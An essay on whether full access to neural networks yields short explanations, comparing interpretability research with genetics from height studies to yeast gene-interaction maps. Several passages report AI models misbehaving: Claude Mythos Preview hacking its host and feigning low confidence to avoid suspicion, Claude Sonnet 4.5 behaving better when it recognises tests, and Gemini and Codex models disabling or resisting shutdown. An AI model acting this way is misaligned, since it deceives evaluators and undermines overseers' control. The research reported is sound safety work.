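Some of this access is expensive or restricted. Few organisations could afford to train one of the largest language models even once, so researchers usually use small networks for experiments that require repeated training. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI also keep the weights of their main models private, so outsiders can't examine those models in full. Neither limit prevents the companies' own researchers from doing the experiments.

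### Two copies and one input

Suppose that a researcher makes two identical copies of a language model, removes one part from the second copy and gives both the same input x. Write F(x) for the output of the intact copy and F₋ₖ(x) for the output of the copy without part k. The effect of part k on that input is

Δₖ(x) = F(x) − F₋ₖ(x)

If an intact copy of the network gives the word "Austin" a probability of 80% and a copy with one part removed gives it 50%, removing that part lowers the probability by 30 percentage points. The researcher doesn't need a significance test, because repeating the experiment would give the same answer.

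A geneticist can't observe the same person with and without a variant. Suppose the geneticist compares two men, one of whom carries an extra copy of a variant that adds 1.4 mm to height. The difference in height between two unrelated men has a standard deviation of about 10 cm, roughly 70 times the effect of the variant, which is why finding such a variant takes so many people. The standard error of the estimate is proportional to the spread in everything else that affects the trait. When two copies of a network differ in only one respect, that spread is zero, so the standard error is zero and one pair is enough.

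The result is exact for one input and one way of removing the part. Setting an activation to zero may have a different effect from setting it to its average, and the effect may also depend on which other parts are present. A researcher who wants the average effect over many inputs has to sample them, but this takes little compute. If the effect varies between inputs with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, 10,000 inputs give an average with a standard error of 0.2 points.

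*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment of this kind on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model from Anthropic. Given a sentence that called for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model correctly answered "Austin". It could have memorised this answer or reached it through an intermediate step, Texas. To find out, the researchers suppressed groups of features by pushing their activations below zero. When they suppressed the features for Dallas, the ones for Texas weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features involved in naming a capital, the model's answer was no longer a capital. Finally, they replaced the Texas features with California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the intermediate step, although the researchers also found a more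 direct route from Dallas to Austin operating alongside it.

With full access to a network, a researcher can alter one neuron, keep everything else the same and measure how the output changes for a chosen input. Nobody could alter a single step inside a person's body in this way to see how it affects the person's height. Full access therefore removes the statistical limit for effects on a chosen input. But testing every neuron in a network of a million would take a million and one runs and produce a list of a million exact effects. Whether anyone could shorten that list is a separate question.

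### Perfect access and the Human Genome Project

Eric Ho, chief executive of the interpretability tools company Goodfire, makes the broadest version of the argument in the company's *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025). He writes that researchers have perfect access to AI systems and, given enough computing power, an unlimited ability to experiment. He expects networks to be more tractable than biological systems because biologists have made remarkable progress with much worse measurements.

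Ho also gives examples of simple patterns inside networks. Some language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by a kind of rotation. Goodfire's researchers could recover a species' place on the tree of life from the activations of Evo 2, a network trained on DNA sequences. These examples are more relevant than full access is to how long an explanation must be, because each replaces a great many numbers with a short description. But they are selected successes, and arithmetic and common descent are unusually orderly subjects. They are weaker evidence that an equally short description exists of, say, what determines whether a chatbot refuses a request.

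In *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, a 2025 Sequoia Capital interview, the investor Roelof Botha suggested a parallel with the Human Genome Project, which produced the first sequence of the human genome between 1990 and 2003. Biologists learned to read DNA and have since begun to edit it to treat diseases. Ho agreed and said Goodfire thinks about the analogy a lot. Reading the genome helped geneticists find thousands of height variants but did not produce a short explanation of height, so the parallel is less encouraging than it sounds. Ho could reply that the project only allowed biologists to read the genome, whereas researchers can read, edit and copy a network from the start.

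Botha also asked whether understanding would level off as networks became more complex. Ho accepted this in part, but said the tools improve along with the networks. Researchers already use language models to label features, for example, so better language models should give better labels. He also said researchers can measure progress by building an interpretable substitute for a network and checking how much of the original it reproduces, then trying to raise that share. But the explanation may get longer as the share rises. For height, the list of variants grew along with the share of the variation geneticists could explain.

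Ho ended the interview by predicting that researchers would "figure it all out" in 2028, perhaps after rethinking what the basic units of a network are. He is more cautious in his essay, where he says that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour can ultimately be explained. He also points out that the field is young. He estimated that fewer than 150 people worldwide worked on interpretability full-time, so the lack of a complete explanation was weak evidence that none exists.

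Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sets a narrower goal in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He wants the equivalent of an MRI scan for AI, a check-up that would probably reveal a wide range of problems, such as a tendency to deceive people or seek power. He would "bet strongly" on achieving this within 5 to 10 years, and he says Anthropic aims to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. Like Ho, he thinks access is an advantage, and he encourages neuroscientists to join the field because data are much easier to collect from artificial networks than from brains. He also describes an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and several other teams identified it, some with the help of interpretability tools.

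Amodei's goal may be achievable even if a full explanation is not, just as a doctor can find a tumour on a scan without explaining how the whole body works. Judging by his figures, a full explanation would probably be very long. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. At one minute per feature, a person would need about 250 working years to go through 30 million and more than 8,000 for a billion. Language models can write the labels, but a person would still need a much shorter account to understand the network.

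### Evolution, microscopes and organisms

Lindsey and colleagues compare training to evolution. Evolution follows simple basic principles but has produced extremely intricate organisms, and a simple training algorithm written by people produces complicated mechanisms that nobody designed. They also compare their tools to the microscope, which let biologists see cells for the first time, and suggest that features are the building blocks of networks as cells are of organisms. They warn against taking this too literally, since cells are well defined while the notion of a feature is still fuzzy and changes as the tools improve.

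If the microscope is the right model, better instruments should lead to better explanations. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They treat its limitations as a guide to future research, and consider their field to be at an early stage, in which researchers need to describe what they see carefully and are still looking for the right concepts. This view doesn't imply a limit on how much researchers can explain.

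It doesn't rule one out, either. The microscope is a favourable example because the discovery of cells simplified biology by showing that all plants and animals consist of the same kind of unit. For height, better measurements mostly revealed more variants. The comparison with evolution fits that outcome at least as well, since evolution also produced the mechanisms that geneticists find hard to summarise.

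Neuroscience is another warning that better data may not produce a theory. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, observes that recordings of brain activity have improved greatly over the past decade, yet a theory linking the brain's computations to intelligent behaviour remains elusive. Ba adds that such theories seem to have become even more elusive as neuroscientists have moved away from highly structured experiments, in which they can control the variables. This gives the optimists some support, because researchers can control the variables when they experiment on neural networks.

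By 2026, journalists were reporting that researchers had begun to study language models as if they were living things. According to *Meet the new biologists treating LLMs like aliens*, an MIT Technology Review article that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted in part, the weights of a 200-billion-parameter model, printed in 14-point type, would cover 46 square miles, roughly the area of San Francisco. In *AI researchers are now studying LLMs as if they were living organisms* (2026), Cal Jeffrey writes that researchers observe a model's behaviour, trace signals inside it and map its regions, without assuming a tidy underlying logic.

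Jeffrey describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers compared how a model processed the statements "bananas are yellow" and "bananas are red". The model used different mechanisms for the two, rather than checking both against the same stored fact as one might expect. This shows the value of access, because the difference would be very difficult to detect from the model's answers alone. But it also makes the explanation longer, since there are two mechanisms to describe where one might have been enough.

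Futurism's *Scientists Now Studying AI as a Novel Biological Organism* (2026) quotes Josh Batson, one of the Anthropic researchers behind the Dallas experiment, who calls the work "very much a biological type of analysis" and "not like math or physics". The article also likens sparse autoencoders to organoids, the miniature organs that biologists study in place of real ones. Batson's contrast matters because physicists can often explain a great deal with a few laws, while biologists usually have to describe many particular mechanisms. Researchers who study networks in the biological way could therefore learn a lot and still not find a short explanation.

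### The assumption that people can understand the result

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe interpretability as a strange science. Mathematicians usually study formal objects by proving theorems, and natural scientists study the physical world by experiment. A neural network is a formal object, an exactly specified mathematical function that people have made, but researchers study it by experiment. They can observe it exactly, reproduce every result, and intervene anywhere with any precision. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare these researchers to a biologist who knows every reaction in every cell of a body, but say that understanding remains elusive because knowing all the arithmetic doesn't explain what it achieves.

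Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer a reason to expect that explanations exist. Networks often perform well on inputs that were not in their training data, which they could not do by memorising answers, so they must have learned some of the world's structure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define structure as compressibility. A network that has learned real regularities should therefore have a description shorter than a list of everything it does, just as the rule for multiplying is shorter than a multiplication table.

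This is a better reason than access for expecting short explanations, but it doesn't show how short they will be. Human language is full of separate facts and exceptions, so a network could handle new sentences well and still need a very long description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that networks may also memorise some answers or rely on collections of faulty rules of thumb. Short descriptions also aren't always helpful. A compressed file is smaller than the original, but it isn't obviously easier to understand.

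Full access to a network lets researchers test explanations more strictly, because they can check every intermediate step as well as the output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. A polygenic score is at best behaviourally faithful, because it predicts height without modelling any of the steps by which a body grows.

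A faithful explanation is still of little use if nobody can understand it. A machine may use concepts that people don't understand. People could probably learn some of these, given effort and good teaching. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the rest alien concepts, which affect the machine's computation but which nobody can translate into human terms. If alien concepts are numerous or important, interpretability may be impossible.

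Their principle of explanatory optimism is the conjecture that this is not the case. It applies to intelligences that contain explanatory knowledge and fall within some "explanatory complexity class", a term they leave for others to define. The strong version holds that humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of such an intelligence, and the weak version holds that they can understand most of it. They give no arguments for either version, but invite other researchers to make the principle precise and prove it. They consider the weak version essential to the field, and say that a convincing case against it should make researchers consider changing direction.

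Even the strong version sets no limit on how long an explanation may be. It assumes that people have enough time, external memory, other aids to thought and "good, concise explanations", so it takes for granted that a short explanation exists, which the sceptics doubt. Someone might understand every step of an explanation that would take thousands of years to read. The length depends on the accuracy required, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a maxim that one can only interpret a network at a given scale of precision. Opponents can therefore accept everything the optimists say about access and still object, without finding any alien concepts, by arguing that even the shortest explanation accurate enough for people's needs is too long to use.

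## The case that access leaves the explanation just as long

A researcher with full access to a network of a million parts could still end up with a list of a million small effects. Sceptics about interpretability can accept every number on that list, but they doubt that a much shorter description would be accurate enough to use.

### The argument in steps

1. A network's behaviour depends on a very large number of parts.
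2. No small subset of the parts accounts for most of the behaviour.
3. To understand the behaviour, a person needs either a small subset of parts or a short rule that covers many of them.
4. Full access is therefore not enough for understanding.

Step 2 is the empirical one, since experiments could show that it holds for some behaviours and fails for others. Hardly anyone disputes step 1, and step 3 is about the limits of human memory and time. The conclusion also needs an unlisted assumption that no short rule covers the parts. This is hard to show, because failing to find a rule doesn't prove that there isn't one.

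Whether step 2 is true may also depend on how much of the behaviour counts as "most". Suppose a network has a million parts whose effects add up, and the second-largest effect is half the size of the largest, the third-largest is a third, and so on. The 750 largest effects then make up half of the total, but reaching 90% takes about 237,000 parts and reaching 99% takes about 866,000. An optimist who says that fewer than a thousandth of the parts explain half of the behaviour and a sceptic who says that a really accurate account needs most of the network would both be right.

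A short rule must also be one that people can use. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) proposes improving explanations by reducing their description length, but notes that standard measures of complexity assume unlimited computing power and so model human readers poorly. For example, the training program and seed for a small network that learns addition from computer-generated examples might fit on one page. They would determine every weight, yet nobody could learn from that page how the network adds.

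### Testing treatments instead of explaining every gene

Daniel Tan, an AI safety researcher, spent about six months on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain networks through their internal parts, before moving to other work. In *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, Tan (2024) compares using mechanistic interpretability for AI safety to trying to cure diseases by understanding every gene in the human genome. Tan grants that this approach is very powerful when it works and that the knowledge could have many later uses. But some diseases still have no effective treatment even though scientists can read the whole genome, and people practised inoculation long before Robert Koch developed germ theory. Tan prefers the equivalent of testing treatments on patients and drawing scientific conclusions from the results.

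In AI, this means experiments on whole systems. One of Tan's favourite examples is the "reversal curse", the finding that a language model trained on statements of the form "A is B" often fails to infer that B is A. Researchers didn't need to look inside the model to find this. One reader of *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability* agreed that only the relation between inputs and outputs ultimately matters, and that studying the internals is worthwhile when it helps explain that relation. The reader also mentioned interpretability researcher Neel Nanda's argument that the reversal curse is obvious to anyone who knows how such models work inside. If so, some knowledge of the parts gives a shorter explanation than experiments on the whole.

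Tan's evidence for step 2 is modest. Tan searched a small Google model, Gemma 2B, for the circuits that make it refuse requests, found little of interest, and came to believe that the insides of models are too messy to explain simply. But Tan also says the findings weren't very good and did little to inform any detailed views, so this belief is more of a general impression from the work. A broader concern is that even a complete explanation of one network would cover only part of the system people use, because companies now surround language models with tools and other software and run many copies together.

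The comparison with medicine also overlooks that doctors can make use of one gene without understanding the rest. Drugs that act on the product of *PCSK9* lower cholesterol, although many other variants also affect cholesterol levels. Still, a plausible story about one part can lead to the wrong prediction, which is a good reason to test treatments. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes how Anthropic studied cases in which its model Claude Mythos Preview tried to hack the computer it was running on. Features for security risks and unsafe code were active at the time, so blocking them seemed likely to help. Instead, it made the model more aggressive, apparently because the model had been using those features to recognise risky actions and avoid them.

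### A terabyte of weights and a paragraph of explanation

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) give a more general reason to expect long explanations. They regard neural networks as complex systems, in which huge numbers of components interact through many weak connections. Scientists usually study such systems at a higher level than their individual components. Meteorologists, for instance, don't predict the weather by following every molecule in the air.

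The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while an explanation that someone could keep in mind would be about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte. It would have to be a billion times shorter than the model. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that if such compression were possible, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model in the first place. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could determine whether an image contained a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved long ago.

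Simple counting supports part of this argument. A kilobyte is 8,000 binary digits, so there are only 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible one-kilobyte explanations, vastly fewer than the number of possible terabyte files. Hardly any of those files could have an exact one-kilobyte description. But training doesn't choose a file at random, and an explanation can be useful without being exact. The argument is also much weaker when the goal is to explain one behaviour rather than a whole model. Someone can learn why a model answered "Austin" without learning enough to rebuild the model. The problem may also be smaller than the file size suggests, since Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves point out that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers.

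Their objection about exceptions is harder to answer. Much of a model's complexity serves unusual cases in which no simple rule gives the right response. A short explanation leaves these cases out, though they are often where the risks lie. In the network with a million shrinking effects, these cases would depend on the hundreds of thousands of small contributions that a short explanation ignores.

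The AI Frontiers essay also reviews past failures. In 2021, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern vanished when they used a different collection of text. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, that handled one task. Those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly, so other parts must also have been involved.

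Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent". Stanford's *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* lists cases that contradict this. In 2013, for example, Zeiler and Fergus found a state-of-the-art image classifier by using a new method of tracing a network's outputs. Their result shows that a partial explanation can be useful, but not that a full one would be short.

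Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to work from the top down. In representation engineering, researchers find patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthen or weaken them, for instance to make a model more honest. They don't have to explain each neuron. But like a short explanation, such a pattern summarizes many cases and can miss exceptions.

### Google DeepMind's change of direction

Nanda leads a team at Google DeepMind that once hoped to reverse-engineer networks completely, recovering everything they compute in a form that people can follow. Wiblin reported in his introduction to a 2025 interview with Nanda that the most ambitious version of this hope was "probably dead". In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, the team says it now chooses particular safety problems and measures progress with proxy tasks, which are objective tests on current models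 that stand in for problems with future ones.

One reason was its experience with sparse autoencoders, which it spent most of 2024 studying. The researchers could measure how accurately an autoencoder reproduced a model's activations, but they couldn't tell how much a given improvement mattered. A substantial error remained, and larger autoencoders found new concepts in what smaller ones had left as error, much as larger samples found new height variants. Nanda says in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that autoencoders were good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses about a model. When researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, simpler methods did better.

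When researchers remove part of a network, the rest can partly compensate, which makes the measured effect misleading. Models also now write long chains of reasoning, use tools and act over many steps, so the process to be explained is much more complicated.

Nanda's favourite example of the new approach is a project at Anthropic. In Anthropic's safety tests, the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time, but it had become much better than earlier models at recognising tests. The researchers recorded its activations on one prompt that suggested a test and on another that suggested a real user. They then subtracted the difference from the model's activations a during the safety tests:

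a′ = a − c(a_test − a_real)

where c sets the strength of the change. The rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. The subtraction might itself have introduced some ideas related to misbehaviour, though Google DeepMind doubts that this explains the result. The researchers had only a very incomplete understanding of the model, and nothing from the attempt at full reverse engineering worked better than this one subtraction. But the example also counts against relying on behaviour alone, because the ordinary tests had given a false 0%.

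In another case, Nanda's team explained a model's behaviour without using its internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through a set of mathematics problems and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say that the shutdown took priority, it always complied. The explanation fits in a sentence, although billions of weights produced the behaviour. It may not apply to other models, since some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt.

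The team's general impression is that networks have some legible structure, which contains the main influences on their behaviour, and a long tail of increasingly messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. Interpretability has succeeded with the legible structure and made little progress on the tail. This is close to step 2, but it is only an impression, and the team says its change of direction doesn't depend on it. The team also doesn't rule out that full reverse engineering could work with enough time, but it wants results within about ten years and thinks most researchers with similar goals would achieve more by working on specific problems.

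One commenter objected that this way of choosing projects discourages the most important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used. Google DeepMind accepts that this might be right and that some researchers should follow their curiosity. The disagreement was still active in 2026. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno, in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, designed that year's programme at a leading machine-learning conference to encourage debate between the two camps. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats them as two of six orientations in the field.

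### A long list of simple rules

Another reply is that a very long list can still count as understanding, which rejects step 3. *The Heuristics Hypothesis*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, defines a heuristic as a simple, local rule that a network has learned from its training data. For example, a rule might respond to the name Michael Jordan by recording "professional basketball player". On this view, a network is a large collection of such rules, some of which use the results of others. It handles new situations by combining the rules in new ways, and any planning it does also relies on them.

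The post distinguishes three degrees of success. In the weakest, researchers can break down any single run of the network into heuristics and reproduce its output from these alone. By the post's guess, this would take between 1,000 and 1,000,000 heuristics, which other language models could help sort. A medium success would cover all the heuristics for one kind of task, and a strong success would cover every heuristic in the network. Several lists of heuristics could be acceptable for the same run, as long as each is faithful, complete, no longer than necessary and understandable.

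At one minute per heuristic, a person would need about 17 hours to read a list of 1,000 and more than eight working years to read a list of 1,000,000. A language model runs separately for each fragment of text it writes, so even a short answer would involve many lists, though they would presumably overlap. A list for one run also may not show what the network would have done with a different input, which is often what people most want to know.

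A more basic objection is that the hypothesis predicts too little. Any computation is a collection of simple rules if the collection can be any size, so the hypothesis is compatible with anything a network might do. The post admits this and says its testable claim is that people will be able to understand the heuristics. But that claim is also too easy to satisfy without a limit on the number of heuristics. Each entry in a telephone directory is a simple rule that anyone can understand, but the directory as a whole has no short explanation. The evidence may also be biased, because simple rules are the easiest mechanisms for researchers to find.

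### A few laws for the whole network

Some researchers with physics backgrounds hope to avoid the long list by finding laws for the network as a whole, like the laws of thermodynamics for a gas. *Interpretability through two lenses*, a 2025 essay, contrasts this with the "biological" approach of mapping features and circuits, which can produce millions of features and astronomically many combinations of them. The essay's aim is instead to find principles that hold across many models.

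Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, set out a detailed version of this programme, which they call learning mechanics. They agree with the sceptics that the difficulty is complexity, since nothing in the training of a network is hidden. But they expect to find regularities beneath the complexity, and they can point to some. In one set of experiments, the best size for the adjustments that training makes to the weights changed as researchers made networks wider. When they used a scaling rule that came from theory, the best size stayed nearly constant, so engineers could find it on a small network and use it on a large one.

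Simon and colleagues also describe image generators with quite different designs that produced nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. If many networks behave alike, the behaviour should depend mainly on what they have in common, and its explanation could be simpler than a description of any one network. Simon and colleagues caution that nobody knows how widely this applies, and that how similar networks appear can depend on how researchers measure similarity.

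Genetics already has a law of this kind. Fisher showed that many small genetic effects add up to a bell curve whatever the genes are, but his result doesn't identify any particular gene or explain any one patient's illness. Simon and colleagues accept a similar limit on their theory, which would not try to describe everything and could not by itself answer questions about what a network's activations mean. They expect it to work alongside the biological approach, as physics supports biology.

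Batson (2026), in *Interpretability*, gives a reason why the methods of physics may work less well on trained networks. Before training, a network's weights are random, and these methods suit it well. After training, it is more like an organism, full of peculiarities that come from its data and from accidents during training. Those peculiarities include much of what people want explained. Batson still hopes for a theory of how they arise, and offers open problems for mathematicians.

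For safety, the most serious objection is that averages can miss rare failures. A chatbot that fails on one request in a million has an almost perfect average score, but if it handles a billion requests a day, it fails 1,000 times daily. A commenter on *Interpretability through two lenses* made this point about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. If a one-sentence rhyme can get around them, a single quantity averaged over millions of parameters will not reveal it.

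Physicists have ways to study rare events and intermediate scales. PrincInt's *Introducing PIRAMID*, which announced a research programme in 2026, argues that the exact state of a trained network is too irregular to reason about, while overall performance hides the structure that matters. The programme looks for statistical descriptions between these two levels. PrincInt's *Statistical Physics for Ambitious Interpretability* reports on a workshop where Indranil Halder presented laws for how the success rate of jailbreaks grows with the number of attempts, and Gaia Grosso described using a method from particle physics to detect unusual activity inside models. Such work could help people estimate how often failures will happen. But a law for the success rate of attacks doesn't identify which attack will succeed, so part of the long list would remain.

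### The case for continuing full reverse engineering

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, argues against giving up on complete explanations in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published a few days after Google DeepMind's post. Gao's evidence bears on step 2 because it suggests that circuits are getting shorter. In 2022, researchers studied how a small language model picks the right name to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". The circuit they found had more than two dozen attention heads, the units that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had more than 1,500. The researchers didn't try to explain the rest of the model.

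Gao's team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. A person can often understand one of these circuits in a day. The team also used a somewhat stricter test than the earlier researchers. They replaced every activation outside the circuit with its average over general training text and checked that the behaviour survived.

The main difficulty is that the team trained new networks to be simple. Breeders who produced a plant whose height depended on only six genes would show that such a plant is possible, but they would not explain the height of ordinary plants. Gao expects researchers to be able to extend the method to existing models. But even in the simplified networks, neurons chosen at random are much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits. Every current method scores zero on the strictest tests Gao can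 devise, and Gao accepts that complete understanding may be impossible.

Gao thinks the attempt is worthwhile because a safety method that works for unknown reasons can stop working without warning. Understanding why it works would help predict whether it will still work on very different future systems. A commenter added that partial methods may achieve less even at their best. If developers train a model to avoid setting off a simple detector, the model may learn to hide the behaviour instead. A deeper explanation could let them correct the cause.

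Another commenter replied that complete human understanding is unattainable, because the world is very detailed, AI systems absorb much of that detail, and no person can hold it all. Looking up only the details that one question requires doesn't help much, because to be certain of the answer, the person would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network could overturn it. A small circuit might explain every example researchers have tried, while another part of the network takes over in a situation they haven't tested.

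Instead of working through the details themselves, researchers can train a second model to describe a network's activations in plain English. Astral Codex Ten reports that Anthropic used this technique on Claude Mythos Preview after Mythos had accidentally found the answers to a test. In the second model's description, Mythos decided to give the correct answer with low confidence because high confidence would look suspicious. This is valuable, and nobody had to read a long list to learn it. But the second model can't explain how it arrived at its description, and it sometimes guesses, so people who rely on it have two networks they don't understand.

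## What happened when geneticists gained control: yeast, bacteria, worms and edited cells

Geneticists who study human populations can do little more than observe, while those who work in laboratories can raise thousands of offspring of the same two parents in identical conditions, delete genes in any combination, silence genes one at a time in human cells, and freeze bacteria to revive them years later. If explanations of human traits are long mainly because geneticists can't experiment on people, explanations of traits in these organisms and cells should be much shorter.

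### Crossing two strains of yeast

In *Finding the sources of missing heritability in a yeast cross* (2013), Bloom, Ehrenreich and colleagues mated a laboratory strain of baker's yeast with a wine strain that differs from it at about 0.5% of DNA letters. They sequenced 1,008 of the offspring and measured how large a colony each formed at different temperatures, on different sugars and with various chemicals added. This gave them 46 heritable traits.

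The design avoids most of the problems of human studies. Each offspring inherits each piece of DNA from one parent or the other at random, so differences in ancestry can't produce false associations. Where the parents differ, each version occurs in about half of the offspring, the frequency at which an effect is easiest to detect. All the strains grow in the same conditions. Yeast cells divide into copies of themselves, so the researchers can measure the same genotype repeatedly.

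Copies of one strain differ only through measurement error and chance, so comparing them shows how much of the variation between strains is genetic. For the median trait, this share was 77%. Adding up the separate effects of variants could account for 52% of the variation between strains, a share called the additive heritability. Interactions accounted for the rest of the genetic variation, between 2% and 54% of it depending on the trait.

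Bloom and colleagues found between 5 and 29 loci per trait, with a median of 12, and these accounted for a median of 88% of the additive heritability. They also identified 78 interacting pairs of loci, but for most traits these explained little of the interaction variance. Growth on the sugar maltose was an exception, with a single pair explaining 71% of that variance.

A thousand yeast were enough to find most of the additive heritability, while height took millions of people. This is partly because the two parents of a cross carry fewer variants than a whole population, and the yeast genome has fewer places where a variant could affect a trait. Bloom and colleagues roughly estimated that these two differences alone would produce at least 15 times as many loci in a human study, or about 180, which is far fewer than the 12,111 variants for height.

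Shen (2013), in *The curse of the missing heritability*, argued that such crosses gain statistical power but lose resolution. A dozen loci may therefore represent more than a dozen variants, since one locus can contain several neighbouring ones. If one variant makes colonies 3% larger and the next makes them 1% smaller, and nearly all offspring inherit both or neither, the two will appear in the cross as a single locus with an effect of 2%.

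Larger crosses proved this concern right:

| Offspring | Traits | Median number of loci per trait | Share of additive heritability explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,008 | 46 | 12 | 88% (median) |
| 4,390 | 20 | 42.5 | 92% (average) |
| 100,000 | 18 | 148 | Most of it, with no large gain over the smaller crosses |

The middle row comes from *Genetic interactions contribute less than additive effects to quantitative trait variation*. The last row comes from *Barcoded bulk QTL mapping reveals highly polygenic and epistatic architecture* (2022), in which Nguyen Ba, Lawrence and colleagues gave each of 100,000 strains its own DNA barcode. They grew all the strains together for 49 generations and sequenced the barcodes to see which strains became more common. When they analysed only 1,000 strains, they found no more than 30 loci for any trait, so the longer lists of loci came from the larger sample.

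Here, unlike with height, a list of loci 12 times longer explained little more. A dozen loci already predicted the offspring of this cross well, because each one summarised the total effect of a long piece of chromosome.

A model that predicts offspring well may still fail for a strain with a single edited DNA letter. Nguyen Ba and colleagues tested this by introducing six individual changes and nine pairs of changes from the vineyard parent into the laboratory parent. Their additive model predicted the general pattern of the results but systematically overestimated the effects. A model with interactions between pairs of loci reduced this error, but its predictions were still moderately accurate at best.

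The researchers found between 42 and 394 such interactions per trait. Including them explained only slightly more of the variation among the offspring, and a neural network that could represent any kind of interaction explained only about another 1%. The interactions therefore mattered more for predicting the edited strains than the offspring, which fits the distinction between functional and statistical epistasis.

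The large cross also shows how much traits differ in the number of loci that matter. For growth with added lithium, one locus directly involved in salt tolerance accounted for 82% of the variance that the model explained, and the other 82 loci shared the rest. That one locus is enough for a rough account of lithium tolerance, but most of the other traits couldn't be summarized so simply. The effects of loci changed even between similar temperatures, in ways that the researchers couldn't predict, and they found it difficult to divide the loci into modules or to separate core genes from peripheral ones.

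A trait can also have only a few causes and still be described poorly by adding up their separate effects. Taylor and Ehrenreich (2014), in *Genetic Interactions Involving Five or More Genes Contribute to a Complex Trait*, studied an unusual colony shape that appears only when yeast carry particular versions of five loci together. They traced each locus to a single gene and showed that deleting any of the five genes removed the shape. Control over the organism led to a short explanation that depends entirely on the combination of genes.

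Choosing a narrower trait reduces the number of detected loci but usually still leaves several. *Genetics of trans-regulatory variation in gene expression* reports the expression of individual genes in 1,012 offspring of the same two strains. Among the 5,643 genes with at least one detectable locus, the median was six loci, half as many as for colony growth in a cross of similar size. A larger cross would probably reveal more.

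### Deleting genes in pairs and threes

Yeast geneticists can delete a gene completely, whereas natural variants usually alter it only slightly. Of the roughly 6,000 yeast genes, only about 1,000 are essential for life in standard laboratory conditions, and deleting any one of about 1,000 others slows growth. Most single deletions therefore have little visible effect. Other genes often compensate for the missing one, so the lack of a visible effect does not show that a gene does nothing.

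To uncover this compensation, Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues (2016), in *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function*, used robots to build more than 23 million double mutants. For essential genes, which they couldn't delete, they used versions that work poorly at a certain temperature. They then compared the growth of each double mutant with the product of the growth rates of the two single mutants:

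ε(AB) = f(AB) − f(A)f(B)

where f is growth relative to normal yeast. If one mutation reduces growth to 80% of normal and another reduces it to 90%, the expected value for both is 72%. A double mutant that reaches only 50% has an ε of −0.22, a negative interaction. The researchers found about 550,000 negative interactions and 350,000 positive ones, in which the double mutant grew better than expected.

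Costanzo and colleagues identified the 900,000 interactions from measurements of colony size. Genes whose products work together tend to interact with the same other genes, so the team compared each gene's whole set of interactions, its profile, with those of other genes. Genes with very similar profiles mostly belonged to the same pathway or protein complex (a group of proteins that work as a unit). These small groups combined into larger ones that shared a biological process, such as DNA repair, and those combined into still larger groups whose products work in the same part of the cell.

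The researchers could also use the map to make predictions and check them. Nobody knew what the essential gene now called *IPA1* did, but its profile resembled those of genes that help to finish the ends of messenger RNA, the molecule that carries a gene's instructions. The researchers then found errors in this process in yeast with a defective *IPA1*. Observing natural yeast populations could hardly have revealed this role.

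Still, the map is much coarser than the data behind it. The main network has 17 regions with recognisable processes, covering 1,343 of the study's 5,416 genes. About 1,000 genes had few interactions and uninformative profiles, at least in the conditions tested. The map also doesn't reproduce individual interactions, so someone who wants to know how a particular double mutant will grow still has to look it up in the data. Even among pairs of genes in the same essential protein complex, where negative interactions are most common, only 63% had one.

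Three mutations make the list longer again. There are about 36 billion possible triples, and Kuzmin, VanderSluis and colleagues (2018), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Genetic Interactions*, tested 195,666 of them, roughly one in 180,000. To find effects that need all three mutations, they subtracted what the single mutants and pairs already predicted:

τ = f(ABC) − f(A)f(B)f(C) − ε(AB)f(C) − ε(AC)f(B) − ε(BC)f(A)

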